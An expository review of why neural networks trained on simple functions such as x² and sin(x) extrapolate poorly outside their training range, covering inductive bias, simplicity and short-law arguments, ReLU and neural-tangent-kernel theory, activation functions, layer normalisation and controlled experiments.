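# Failure of neural networks to extrapolate simple arithmetic and physical laws

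## Extrapolation, short laws and what the data leave open

A neural network can learn to add, multiply or predict the path of a thrown ball from examples alone. Its answers are often accurate to about a percent within the range of those examples, but just outside that range the error can be larger than the correct answer. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network on sin(x) for x between −π and π. Its average error was about 0.3% in that range, but between π and 3π the error was 155.9%, which is worse than answering zero everywhere.

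Researchers have demonstrated failures of this kind on simple polynomials since 1992. The failures still puzzle people because sin(x) and x² are short rules, which anyone who recognises them can continue forever. Many people also believe that training favours simple explanations. If they are right, the network should have found the rule.

### Fitting a network to examples

The plainest kind of network is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). It takes in one or more numbers, forms weighted sums of them, passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function (the activation function) and repeats this with the results, layer after layer. With one input and one layer of m units in the middle, the whole network is the formula

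f(x) = c + a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘx + bₘ)

Here σ is the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The adjustable numbers a, b, c and w are loosely called the weights. Each setting of the weights determines one function, and learning means finding a good setting, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*.

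Gradient descent does the finding. The weights start at random values. A loss function measures how badly the network fits the n training examples, usually by the average squared error:

L = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The algorithm uses calculus to compute the slope of L with respect to every weight, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers L. It repeats this for thousands of steps. The loss includes only the network's predictions at the training inputs, so if those inputs all lie between 1 and 2, it doesn't include the prediction at x = 10. Training still changes that prediction, because the same weights produce every output, but the changes don't depend on its error.

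The region from which the training inputs come is the training support. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, use it to define the quantity at issue. Let g be the true function, f the trained network, D the training support and X the larger domain on which someone wants predictions. Choose a distribution P over the part of X that lies outside D, and a loss ℓ that compares two outputs. The extrapolation error is then the average loss under P:

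E[ℓ(f(x), g(x))], with x drawn from P

Extrapolation is prediction outside D, and interpolation is prediction inside it. The error depends on P, so an error figure means little unless the test range is given with it. A network may predict tolerably well just outside D and terribly further out.

A rival definition draws the line elsewhere. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) counts a prediction as interpolation only if the new input lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest convex region that contains them all. In more than about 100 dimensions a new input almost never does, unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension, so on that definition an image classifier extrapolates all the time. For laws with a handful of inputs the two definitions mostly agree. They part where the support has a hole: after training on [−2,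 −1] and [1, 2], a prediction at 0 is extrapolation by the support and interpolation by the hull. (Statisticians also say that a model "interpolates" when it fits every training point exactly, which is a different matter again.)

As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, classical learning theory assumes that training examples and new examples are independent draws from one distribution. Under that assumption, and with a limited enough class of functions, a low training error is good evidence of a low error on new cases. The theory offers no such guarantee for inputs that the training distribution never produces.

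### Many functions through the same points

Take y = x² and sample it at 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2. The function

x² + c(x − 1)(x − 1.25)(x − 1.5)(x − 1.75)(x − 2)

passes through all five samples whatever number c is, because the added term vanishes at each of them. That already makes infinitely many perfect fits. With c = 1, the new function stays within 0.004 of x² everywhere between 1 and 2. At x = 3 it gives about 15.6 where x² gives 9. At x = 10 it gives about 44,279 where x² gives 100.

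More samples from the interval would rule out this particular rival, but not the function that equals x² up to x = 2 and then follows the tangent line, 4x − 4. That function agrees with x² at every point of the interval, but at x = 10 it gives 36 instead of 100. It is a plausible rival because ReLU networks continue in nearly straight lines outside their data.

More data improves the fit inside the training region. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network of ten units on samples of x² between −1 and 4. Its output was a chain of straight pieces that met the parabola only at isolated points and missed it by up to 0.270. In another experiment, they kept the size of the network fixed and raised the number of samples from 5 to 150. The error inside the training region fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12,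 so the extra samples had mostly improved the placement of the bends. Beyond the last bend, the output of such a network is a straight line, however well the bends are placed.

### How well can any test separate two candidates?

A reader may dismiss the tangent-line rival because its curvature changes abruptly. Aguilar and colleagues use a pair of plausible-looking functions, the power law x² and the exponential 4^(x−1). Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2. Between those points, their root-mean-square difference is 7.5% of the size of x². At x = 10, the power law equals 100 and the exponential equals 262,144.

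Their general definition runs as follows. Let W be a window, the region that supplies the training inputs. Two candidate laws P₁ and P₂ are observationally equivalent on W, to within ε, if the root-mean-square gap between them over the training distribution is at most ε:

(E[(P₁(x) − P₂(x))²])^½ ≤ ε

Now suppose that one of the two laws generates n data points on W, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ. A test is any procedure that looks at the n points and names one of the two laws. Proposition 1 of the paper bounds the chance that a test answers correctly in the worse of the two cases:

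min over k of Pr(test names Pₖ when Pₖ is true) ≤ Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so Φ(0) is one half, the success rate of random guessing. The minimum is needed because a test that always outputs P₁ would be right whenever P₁ was true. Training loss, loss on held-out points from W and cross-validation all count as tests here.

To prove this, it is enough to bound the average success rate over the two laws, because the lower of the two rates cannot exceed their average. For fixed inputs, the n noisy outputs form a point in n-dimensional space, scattered around a centre determined by the true law. No procedure has a higher average success rate than choosing the nearer of the two laws' centres, which succeeds with probability Φ(S/2σ), where S is the distance between them. S² is a sum of n squared gaps, so its average over random inputs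 is at most nε². Because Φ(√v/2σ) is concave in v, the success rate averaged over those inputs cannot exceed the stated bound.

With a gap of 0.071 and noise of 0.5, the ceiling on the chance of success is 59% for 10 data points, 84% for 200 and above 99.9% for 2,000. The bound is therefore restrictive only when the noise is large relative to the gap, or more exactly when √n · ε is well below σ. Past that point it allows near-certain success, and Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that their toy experiments lie there. In the experiment comparing x² with 4^(x−1), with a gap of about 0.19 and noise of 0.2, forty samples already put the ceiling above 99%. Yet an MLP trained on the x² data had an error of 1.2% inside the window and 85.1% between 2 and 10, so its failure cannot be due to too little information to tell the two laws apart.

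More or cleaner data does not help when two laws agree exactly on the window. For x² and its tangent-line rival, the gap there is zero, so the ceiling is one half for every n, however precise the measurements. But two polynomials that coincide on an interval coincide everywhere, so someone who assumes in advance that the law is a polynomial, and has noiseless data, can determine the continuation from an interval of any length. This assumption excludes the tangent-line rival, and it has to come from outside the data.

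Ambiguity also causes trouble in practice where the bound no longer applies. In 300 trials on data from sin(x), Aguilar and colleagues used cross-validation to choose among a periodic representation, two polynomial ones and the raw input. (Cross-validation repeatedly hides part of the training data and scores each candidate on the hidden part.) It selected the periodic representation in 81.3% of trials and a polynomial one in the other 56. When they instead scored the candidates on a narrow range just beyond the training data, the periodic representation scored best every time.

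### Inductive bias

Something besides fit must therefore determine how a learner extrapolates. This is called inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. A bias may restrict the learner to certain functions, such as straight lines, or rank functions that fit equally well. Neural networks have both kinds. The architecture and activation function limit which functions a network can express, while the random initial weights and the path of gradient descent determine which of the fitting functions it reaches. This second kind of bias can sometimes be stated exactly. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that in linear regression with at least as many features as examples, stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, reaches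 the perfect fit with the smallest weights, even though the loss has no term for their size.

The "no-free-lunch" theorems are usually taken to show that no bias is right everywhere. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) says that a learning method can be justified relative to its assumptions, but that no set of assumptions is justified for every learning situation. Those theorems range over every conceivable function, so one can escape them by assuming, say, smoothness. Aguilar and colleagues point out that their own result needs only two smooth candidates, and that only data from beyond the window can overcome it.

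The sine experiment shows how much extrapolation can depend on an inductive bias. A degree-9 polynomial stays within about 1% of sin(x) on [−π, π] but diverges from it outside that range. When the researchers gave their MLP sin(x) and cos(x) instead of x, which built in an assumption of periodicity, its error between π and 3π fell from 155.9% to 0.3%. That assumption happened to be correct for the sine function, but measured against the polynomial, the same predictions have an error of 99.8%.

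### The short-law claim

The bias with the best reputation is Occam's razor, the rule of choosing the simplest function that fits the data. One way to make "simplest" precise is Kolmogorov complexity, K(s), which is the length of the shortest program that prints a string of symbols s. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, give the example of a thousand binary digits of π, beginning 11001001, which look patternless even though a short program prints them. Similarly, a table of ten thousand values of x² fills many pages, but one line of code reproduces it. A short law, in this sense, is an equation or program far shorter than the data it accounts for.

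No algorithm can compute K in general, a consequence of the halting problem, so practitioners use computable substitutes such as minimum description length (MDL), as *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) explains. K also depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant that is the same for all strings. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it can decide the choice between x² and 4^(x−1), which are each only a few characters long. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that an encoding that makes one hypothesis short can always be replaced by another that makes it long.

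The idea that *causal* laws are the shortest descriptions comes from Janzing and Schölkopf, who credit an earlier formulation to Lemeire and Dirkx. Their Postulate 7 concerns a set of variables and a proposed diagram of which causes which. It accepts the diagram only if the shortest description of the joint distribution consists of separate shortest descriptions of the mechanisms, one for each variable given its direct causes:

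K(P(X₁, …, Xₙ)) = Σ K(P(Xⱼ | direct causes of Xⱼ)), up to a constant

In their worked example, X is a switch with two positions and Y is a measurement whose values form two equal bell curves, one for each position. If X causes Y, the description needs only a fair switch and a bell curve that shifts when the switch flips. If Y causes X, the description needs a two-humped distribution for Y and an S-shaped curve for the probability of X, and the position and slope of that curve must match the humps exactly. The same parameters then appear in both parts as an unexplained coincidence, so the postulate rules out that direction.

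This is a rule for choosing between causal diagrams. It does not mention neural networks or prediction outside a training range, and its inventors express "some unease" about the complexity of a "true distribution", whose probabilities may not be computable. Many researchers hold a similar belief about physics without the formalism. Rowan (2026), in *From inverse problems to neural operators*, takes it as an empirical fact that the equations governing physical systems are simple and have few terms, but grants that scientists may also favour simple equations because they are easier to work with.

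Short laws lead to successful extrapolation only if the learner looks for them. The ideal case is the minimum description length (MDL) learner, which *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines as the rule that selects the shortest predictor consistent with the data. A predictor that is wrong only outside the training support fits every sample, so it is not excluded by the standard argument for MDL, which is that a wrong predictor is unlikely to fit every sample. Only its greater length can rule it out. In real networks, gradient descent tends to find "simple functions", a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) equates this bias with minimum description length.

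Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, claim that of all the models that fit the training data, the one that generalises beyond the data is typically the simplest. Assuming that the true model is the simplest fit, they prove that a learner with an explicit penalty on complexity recovers it, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/n when the true model is simpler than every rival by a fixed margin. In their experiment, simplicity meant small weights, and the function to learn was the identity, which is linear. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual model to generalisation without such an assumption.

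Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, extend the claim to language models. They argue that a model that compressed the internet optimally would store once the rule that things on Earth fall at 9.8 m/s², and reuse it for both apples and iron balls. If larger models keep improving as they have, such a model "may have no choice but to learn (algorithmic) causality". They also warn that two programs can give identical outputs even when one reuses a single stored mechanism and the other is a sprawling network. The usual training loss is the same for both, so something else has to favour the compact program.

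The short-law claim is that causal laws are the shortest descriptions of the data they generate, so a learner that prefers simple functions should find them and extrapolate. The errors on sin(x) and x² show that some trained networks miss the short law. This could be because gradient descent has no preference for short descriptions, or because it prefers descriptions that are short in a language where a straight line from the edge of the data is shorter than a parabola. The errors alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

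## Theory: how trained networks continue beyond their data

The architecture partly determines how a network extrapolates, even before training. In the one-layer formula of the previous section, unit i contributes aᵢ·ReLU(wᵢx + bᵢ), which is zero on one side of the point x = −bᵢ/wᵢ and a straight line of slope aᵢwᵢ on the other. The sum of m such terms is a chain of straight pieces with at most m bends. To the right of the last bend, the slope is constant and equals the sum of aᵢwᵢ over all units with positive wᵢ.

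Deeper networks apply weighted sums and further ReLUs to functions that are already piecewise linear, which adds only finitely many bends. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, prove that for a ReLU network of any fixed depth and width, with any weights, the output along any ray from the origin approaches a straight line. No such network can therefore keep approximating x² or sin(x) as x grows without bound.

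The theorem leaves open how soon the network becomes straight. Consider a network of 100 units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(x − 1) + 2ReLU(x − 2) + … + 2ReLU(x − 99)

A ReLU network can equal x² at every whole number from 0 to 100 and be off by no more than 0.25 between them. If someone trained a network on inputs between 0 and 3 and got these weights, it would extrapolate well up to 100 and fail only after that. Xu and colleagues also stress that a network with finitely many linear pieces must eventually become linear, but can still match the target far beyond the data. Where it becomes linear depends on the weights that training finds.

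### Three points on a parabola

Suppose the training data are the points of y = x² at x = 1, 2 and 3. The line segments joining them have slopes 3 and 5. Continuing the last segment to x = 6 gives 9 + 5 × 3 = 24, but the true value is 36. The 100-unit network above passes through the same three points and gives 36. Both functions fit the data perfectly, so the choice between them depends on an inductive bias.

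One candidate is weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises large weights. If the penalty is tiny, the learner still fits the data, but among the perfect fits it chooses the one with the smallest weights, as measured by

C = ½ Σ (aᵢ² + wᵢ²)

The penalty does not include the biases bᵢ. Unit i changes the network's slope by |aᵢwᵢ| at its bend. Multiplying wᵢ and bᵢ by a positive number and dividing aᵢ by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so the learner can choose the scaling that minimizes the penalty. This scaling makes |aᵢ| = |wᵢ|, and unit i then adds exactly |aᵢwᵢ| to the penalty. The network's total penalty is therefore the sum of the absolute changes in slope at its bends, which is 1 + 2 × 99 = 199 for the 100-unit network.

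Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D is Nearest Neighbor Curvature*, works out which functions minimise this penalty when the network also has an unpenalised linear term, ax + b. Beyond the outermost data points, all of them continue the line through the last two points on that side. In the three-point example, the slope has to average 3 between x = 1 and x = 2, and 5 between x = 2 and x = 3, so it must change by at least 2 in total. If it changes by no more than 2, it can never fall below 3 or rise above 5. Since it averages 5 on the second interval, it must equal 5 throughout, and any later change would increase the penalty. The prediction at x = 6 is therefore 24. Denser samples would bring the last segment close to the tangent at x = 3, which reaches 27 at x = 6.

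The free linear term is a mathematical convenience that ordinary networks lack. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, show that without it the minimum cost of a function is the larger of two numbers:

max( total change in slope, |slope at far left + slope at far right| )

The second number appears because any overall slope must now come from penalised units. The three-point fit, with outer slopes of 3 and 5, would have a penalty of 8. Several functions reduce this to 5 by flattening one or both ends. Their final slopes range from 2 to 5, so at x = 6 they predict between 15 and 24, well below the true value of 36.

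The preference for the least total change in slope works well inside the data. Hanin proves that if the target's slope is at most L in size and the data are m evenly spaced samples on [0, 1], a fit that minimizes this total is off by at most 2L/m anywhere on the interval. No method can guarantee more than a constant-factor improvement from that information. The same preference rules out continuing as a parabola, because the total change in the slope of x² is infinite over the whole line, while a curve that follows x² up to 3 and then goes straight has a finite total. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) extends the analysis to functions of several inputs.

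Savarese and colleagues trained networks of 20 and 100 units on ten points with a very small weight penalty. Both networks reached the minimum cost, but they learned different functions. Hanin calls it "plausible but by no means obvious" that gradient descent with a fading penalty finds such minimum-cost fits in general, and leaves the question open.

### The neural tangent kernel regime

To analyse gradient descent, theorists often study an idealised network with infinitely many units per layer, suitably scaled random initial weights and infinitesimally small training steps. This is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. Each weight barely changes during training, but there are so many weights that the output can still change enough to fit the data. The network then behaves as if its output were a linear function of its weights. Its features, which are the derivatives of the output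 with respect to each weight, stay at their random initial values, and training changes only how much each feature contributes to the output.

The neural tangent kernel of two inputs, NTK(x, x′), is the inner product of their feature vectors. It measures how much a training step on x′ moves the prediction at x. Averaged over random starts, the fully trained network is a weighted sum of kernels, one for each training point:

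f(x) = c₁·NTK(x, x₁) + … + cₙ·NTK(x, xₙ)

The condition that f fit every training point determines the coefficients c. Among all functions built from these features that fit the data, f is the one with the smallest feature weights. For a network with one input and one layer of ReLU units, the kernel works out, up to a constant factor, as

NTK(x, x′) = 2(xx′ + 1)(π − θ) + |x − x′|, with θ = |arctan x − arctan x′|

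For the three points on the parabola, the coefficients are about −0.151, −0.939 and 0.842, and the prediction at x = 6 is 18.8. The slope drops from 4.99 to 3.30 at the last training point, then falls no further than 3.23, however large x becomes. The idealised network becomes almost linear at the edge of its data, but with a lower slope than the last segment.

Xu and colleagues prove that this is the general pattern. Their Theorem 1 concerns a two-layer ReLU network (one layer of ReLU units and an output layer) trained with squared loss in the NTK regime. Pick a direction v in the input space and move out to the point tv. As t grows, the change in output over a further step of length h satisfies

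f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → β·h

where the slope β depends on the direction and on the training data. The measured slope comes within ε of β once t is larger than some constant divided by ε, so the error shrinks like 1/t. The constant also depends on the data and the direction. The theorem therefore gives a rate of straightening, but no distance that holds for every problem.

The proof tracks which hidden units are on as t grows. Appending a constant 1 to each input accounts for the bias and turns the point tv into (tv, 1). A hidden unit with random weight vector w is on if w·(tv, 1) is positive, or equivalently if w·(v, 1/t) is positive. As t grows, the vector (v, 1/t) turns towards (v, 0), and the angle between them is arctan(1/t), which is less than 1/t. Only units whose weight vectors lie in a wedge of that angle have yet to switch, and all the others contribute exact straight lines from there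 on. The features of units that switch between t and t + h grow in proportion to t, but the share of such units falls like h/t², so their effect on the slope also tends to zero.

In a network with one input, each unit bends at −b/w, where b and w are independent standard normal variables in this set-up. The share of units that bend to the right of t is therefore arctan(1/t)/π, which is 25% for t = 1, 3.2% for t = 10 and 0.3% for t = 100. Most of the bends lie near zero, and in the NTK regime training cannot move them.

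The crowding of bends around zero also produces an exception. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, considers training inputs that all lie extremely far away in one direction, and asks for predictions near the origin. That is extrapolation too, but into the region where units switch most often, and there the network follows a quadratic curve. With one input and data far to the left, every training point contributes a multiple of the same function:

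1 − πx + 2x·arctan(x)

Close to zero, this is approximately 1 − πx + 2x². According to Kim's theorem, all derivatives above the second vanish, but the next term in this formula is −(2/3)x⁴, so the function is only approximately quadratic, and only near the origin. The training values affect only the multiple, so the curvature comes from the random placement of the bends. Such a network would recover a parabola it had been trained on only by luck.

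### Do ordinary networks go straight?

Real networks have finite width and are trained with finite step sizes. Xu and colleagues tested more than 2,000 combinations of datasets and training settings, using networks with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer. The targets were simple nonlinear functions such as quadratics and cosines. For each trained network, they drew 5,000 random directions. They fitted a straight line to about a hundred predictions along each direction, starting at the edge of the training support and extending beyond it by ten times its range.

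They scored each line by R², the share of the variation in the predictions that the line explains. They state in the main text that R² was always above 0.99, but the appendix gives the more careful claim that this held for more than 96% of the results. Either way, the networks' predictions were close to a straight line over most of that distance, well outside the conditions of the theorem.

R² is a lenient measure over such a long range, though. A straight line fitted to x² over the same range would explain about 95% of its variation. A score of 0.99 is high enough to distinguish the predictions from a parabola, but they could still curve somewhat just past the edge of the data.

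### When the straight continuation is correct

Linear extrapolation is correct for a linear target, provided the network has the right slope in every direction. Xu and colleagues give two conditions that ensure this in the NTK regime. By their Lemma 1, if the target is linear in d dimensions and the training set includes d mutually perpendicular inputs and their d opposites, the trained two-layer network equals the target everywhere. They confirmed this by computing the infinitely wide network directly on 100 randomly rotated training sets, and the test error was zero to machine precision.

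A network with one input shows why the training data needs opposite points. The proof leaves out the biases, so every unit bends at zero, and the network has one slope for positive inputs and another for negative ones. A training point at x = 1 fixes only the first slope, and adding one at x = −1 fixes the second.

Training data is rarely chosen this precisely in practice, so Theorem 2 replaces the 2d special points with a condition on the training support. The support must contain a connected region that every ray from the origin passes through, such as a cube centred on the origin. As the number of examples grows, the network's prediction at every input then converges to the linear target. Linear regression needs less data, since any d linearly independent examples without noise determine its answer. The network needs more because it can express a different slope in each direction.

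The condition of Theorem 2 also matters in ordinary training. When Xu and colleagues held one input coordinate at 0.1 throughout training, or allowed some coordinates to take only positive values, errors outside the training data became much larger for linear targets. Masses and distances are never negative, so a network that receives them as raw inputs cannot meet the condition. This may do little harm if the network is never given negative masses, but the guarantee no longer applies.

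Networks can also extrapolate some nonlinear targets, as long as the targets are linear along each ray. The networks in the same study could extrapolate one such target, the sum |x₁| + |x₂|, with suitable training settings. Rocha and colleagues add that the data must show every bend in the target. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth wave with fifty teeth exactly, but if it is trained on only three of them, nothing in the training data would lead it to produce the other forty-seven.

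### Other activation functions

Smooth activation functions remove the sharp bends, but the behaviour of a single unit far from zero still limits the whole network. The functions tanh and sigmoid level off on both sides, so a network built from them does the same. Ziyin and colleagues prove that a tanh network of any fixed depth approaches a constant along every ray. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, add a rate for networks with one input, trained on an interval from a to b. There are constants C, κ and f₊, which depend on the weights, such that

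|f(x) − f₊| ≤ C·exp(−κ(x − b)) as x → ∞

and a matching bound holds on the left. Their informal summary has the network converge to a constant as it approaches the border of the training domain. The proof concerns the limit at infinity, which is a weaker claim. A small κ can postpone the levelling off for a long way: tanh(0.01x) stays within half a percent of the straight line 0.01x up to x = 10, and reaches 99% of its final value only at about x = 265.

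The plateau can differ from the last value in the data. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on x² between −3 and 3, where the target reaches 9 at both ends. Outside that range, the output kept rising before it levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

GELU, which is standard in the transformer networks behind current language models, multiplies its input by Φ of that input, where Φ is again the normal distribution function. One GELU unit grows linearly on the right and fades to zero on the left. A unit with a negative input weight does the reverse, so a GELU network can grow in both directions. The sum of one unit of each kind, for example, grows like |x|.

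Rocha and colleagues measured this in a network of 64 GELU units they had trained on x² between −3 and 3. Thirty-four units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. The network's slope was 5.50 on the far right and −5.93 on the far left. It returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200, while x² is 40,000 at both points. They repeated the training with several widths and random seeds, and the outputs of 14 of 15 networks grew without limit on both sides. The remaining network fitted the data poorly, and all its input weights were positive, so its output flattened on the left.

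Activation functions with other shapes avoid these limits but have their own. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network with the activation function x² extrapolates quadratic targets well. A four-layer version fails because repeated squaring produces polynomials of higher degree. Ziyin and colleagues propose x + sin²(x), which keeps oscillating however far the input is from zero. They prove that a single wide enough layer of these units can approximate any continuous periodic function over the whole real line, but not that training will find the right weights. In both cases, the designer built the right kind of curve into the network before training.

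### Layer normalisation

Many modern networks also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. This makes the network's output level off for large inputs. With one input x, the values entering the first hidden layer are wᵢx + bᵢ. At x = 10,000 these values are about ten times those at x = 1,000, and normalisation removes the factor of ten, so the rest of the network receives nearly the same values in both cases.

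In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove a result for fully connected networks with ReLU or similar activation functions in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. For any training set, a single normalisation step anywhere in the network keeps the output, averaged over random initialisations, within a finite bound across all inputs. Without that step, some training sets make the average output grow without limit. They also trained ordinary networks with two layers of 128 units on a sine, a straight line and a parabola. The ReLU networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the normalised ones soon levelled off.

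A bounded output can still be badly wrong. On the straight line, only the plain network produced the right kind of continuation. Rocha and colleagues therefore restrict their claim of unlimited growth to regression networks without normalisation. They cite experiments by Kang and colleagues on eight datasets, in which the outputs of networks with high-dimensional inputs drifted towards a constant, roughly the best guess a model can make if it ignores its input.

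The guarantee also depends on training. Ziomek and colleagues construct a network with layer normalisation whose weights can be set to reach the lowest possible training loss while making its outputs arbitrarily large. Since the architecture allows these solutions, only an argument about where gradient descent goes from a random start can rule them out.

### What the theorems assume

That argument works mainly in the NTK regime, where a network's features stay fixed at their random initial values, so the bends of a ReLU network do not move. Ordinary networks change their features during training. The theory therefore cannot describe how extra data improved the placement of the bends in the small network of Rocha and colleagues, or show whether a network that changes its features might find ones better suited to the law behind the data.

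The theorems about networks with the smallest weights let the bends move, but they assume that training reaches those weights. The limits that Ziyin and colleagues and Dakhmouche and Gorji prove hold for any weights, trained or untrained, so they cannot give the distance at which the limiting behaviour begins. Xu and colleagues prove their rate only for two-layer networks, though they expect the technique to extend to deeper ones.

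For the three points on the parabola, these assumptions give different predictions at x = 6: exactly 24 with a free linear term, anything from 15 to 24 without it, and 18.8 in the NTK regime. All are far below the true value of 36, but the theory does not determine which of them, if any, a standard network with standard training will produce.

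## Controlled experiments on simple functions

Xu and colleagues cite two 1992 papers, one by Barnard and Wessels and one by Haley and Soloway, as early evidence that MLPs extrapolate simple polynomials badly. Later experimenters used equally simple target functions but varied one factor at a time: the activation function, the target, the training data or the form of the inputs.

### The identity function

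In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained networks to learn the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Each network took in one number and had three hidden layers of eight units. The training numbers lay between −5 and 5, and the test numbers between −20 and 20. The networks differed only in their activation function, and all were trained for 10,000 steps with squared error and a learning rate of 0.01. Each point on the error curves is an average over 100 networks. The error was small inside the training range and rose steeply on both sides of it.

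They also tested the networks on every whole number from −1,000 to 1,000. A network that always outputs zero has an average error of about 500 on this test. The error was 98.7% of that figure for tanh, 98.6% for sigmoid, 16.7% for ReLU and 2.9% for PReLU. PReLU is a version of ReLU with an adjustable slope for negative inputs, and it becomes a straight line if that slope reaches 1. Networks with no activation function, which can compute only linear functions, had practically no error.

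The results fit the limiting behaviour of each activation function. The tanh networks' average error of 493.65 would be expected if their outputs levelled off at about ±6.6, slightly beyond the training range. The ReLU result is harder to interpret because the same average could arise if every network continued in a straight line whose slope was wrong by a sixth, or if a third of the networks went flat on one side and the rest were exactly right. In the second case, most of the ReLU networks would have learned the identity function.

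### Curved targets and missing directions

Xu and colleagues ran broader tests on the larger networks described in the previous section. For the nonlinear targets, they drew 20,000 training examples with one, two or eight inputs. In the simplest version, each input lay between −0.5 and 0.5 or between −1 and 1 during training, and the test range extended to ±2, ±5 or ±10. They chose the best version of each network using only its error on held-out data from the training range.

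The networks failed on quadratics, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. Linear extrapolation explains all three failures. The tangent to x² at x = 1 reaches 19 at x = 10, instead of the true value of 100. The tangent to √x at the same point reaches 5.5, instead of about 3.2. The cosine used, cos(2πx), changes direction every half unit, so no straight line follows it for long.

The networks extrapolated well on linear targets under many different training settings, but their success on the sum of absolute values depended more on hyperparameters such as learning rate and width.

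The test region includes the training region. When a network with one input is trained up to 1 and tested up to 2, half of the test points require no extrapolation, which makes the network look better than it is. With eight inputs, the share falls to 1 in 256. The errors are also percentages of the true value, so they become very large wherever a cosine or a quadratic passes close to zero. The ranking of the targets is therefore more informative than the size of any one error.

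The good results on linear targets seem to conflict with the 16.7% error of Trask's ReLU networks on the identity function, which is also linear. Trask's networks were much narrower, which may explain the difference, but neither study tested this.

In further experiments, Xu and colleagues kept the target linear, training on inputs up to 5 or 10 and testing on inputs up to 20 or 50. As noted in the previous section, errors grew much larger when they fixed the first input at 0.1 or restricted some inputs to one sign.

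The two restrictions cause different problems. Suppose the target is y = 5x₁ + 2x₂, and x₁ equals 0.1 in every training example. Then y = 0.5 + 2x₂ fits the data equally well, so even linear regression with an intercept cannot determine the coefficient of x₁. If x₁ instead varies but is always positive, linear regression recovers both coefficients. A ReLU network may still fail, because it is flexible enough to learn 5·ReLU(x₁) + 2x₂, which matches the target when x₁ is positive but not when x₁ is negative.

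### Supplying the missing function

If a network lacks the right kind of curve, an experimenter can supply it through a feature map, which transforms the inputs before they reach the network. In a sine experiment by Aguilar and colleagues, for example, replacing x with the pair (sin x, cos x) cut the error outside the training range from 155.9% to 0.3%. Both cases used the same MLP, with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units, and both had an error of 0.3% on the training range.

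The ratio of about 520 makes the success look more impressive than it is, because the answer is one of the two inputs. The network only has to copy sin x and ignore cos x. The feature map also turns extrapolation into interpolation, since the test points (sin x, cos x) fall on the same circle as the training points.

Taking logarithms of both sides of y = x² gives a straight line, log y = 2 log x, but the learner still has to extrapolate. Aguilar and colleagues trained on noisy samples with x between 1 and 2 and tested between 2 and 10. On the logarithmic scale, the training inputs run from 0 to 0.69 and the test inputs from 0.69 to 2.30. Linear regression extrapolated with an error of 3.2%, which came from noise in the fit. A small error in the exponent causes a larger error in the prediction. For example, an exponent of 2.02 instead of 2 makes the prediction at x = 10 about 5% too high.

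An MLP given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%, barely better than the 85.1% without them. If its predictions were too low throughout, this error means they averaged about 7, while x² averages about 41 over the test range. The largest training value, before noise, was 4. The output must have stopped rising soon after the edge of the data, as expected of tanh units. A ReLU network, which continues in a straight line, might do better on a target that is straight on the logarithmic scale, so the result doesn't show that every MLP would fail.

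Another of their experiments used the target sin x · cos 2x, with x between −π and π in training and between 2π and 4π in the test. The inputs were sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x, so the target was a product of two inputs. A further experiment used the equation for a simple chemical reaction, in which a concentration x₁ changes at the rate F − Bx₁ − Rx₁x₂, where F, B and R are constants. The inputs were x₁ and the product x₁x₂. Both concentrations lay between 0.4 and 1.2 in training, and between 0 and 2 but outside the training square in the test.

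| Target | Inputs supplied | Error of linear regression | Error of MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin x | sin x, cos x | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| x² (as log y) | log x | 3.2% | 83.3% |
| Reaction rate | x₁, x₁x₂ | 0.0% | 16.9% |
| sin x · cos 2x | sin x, cos x, sin 2x, cos 2x | about 82% | 2.5% |

Across the four results, linear regression succeeded when the target was a weighted sum of the supplied inputs, however far the test inputs were from the training range. The MLP could also form the product needed for sin x · cos 2x, but it succeeded only when the feature map put the test inputs within the range of the training inputs. For the reaction, where the MLP had to extrapolate, supplying the right inputs reduced its error only from 24.4% to 16.9%.

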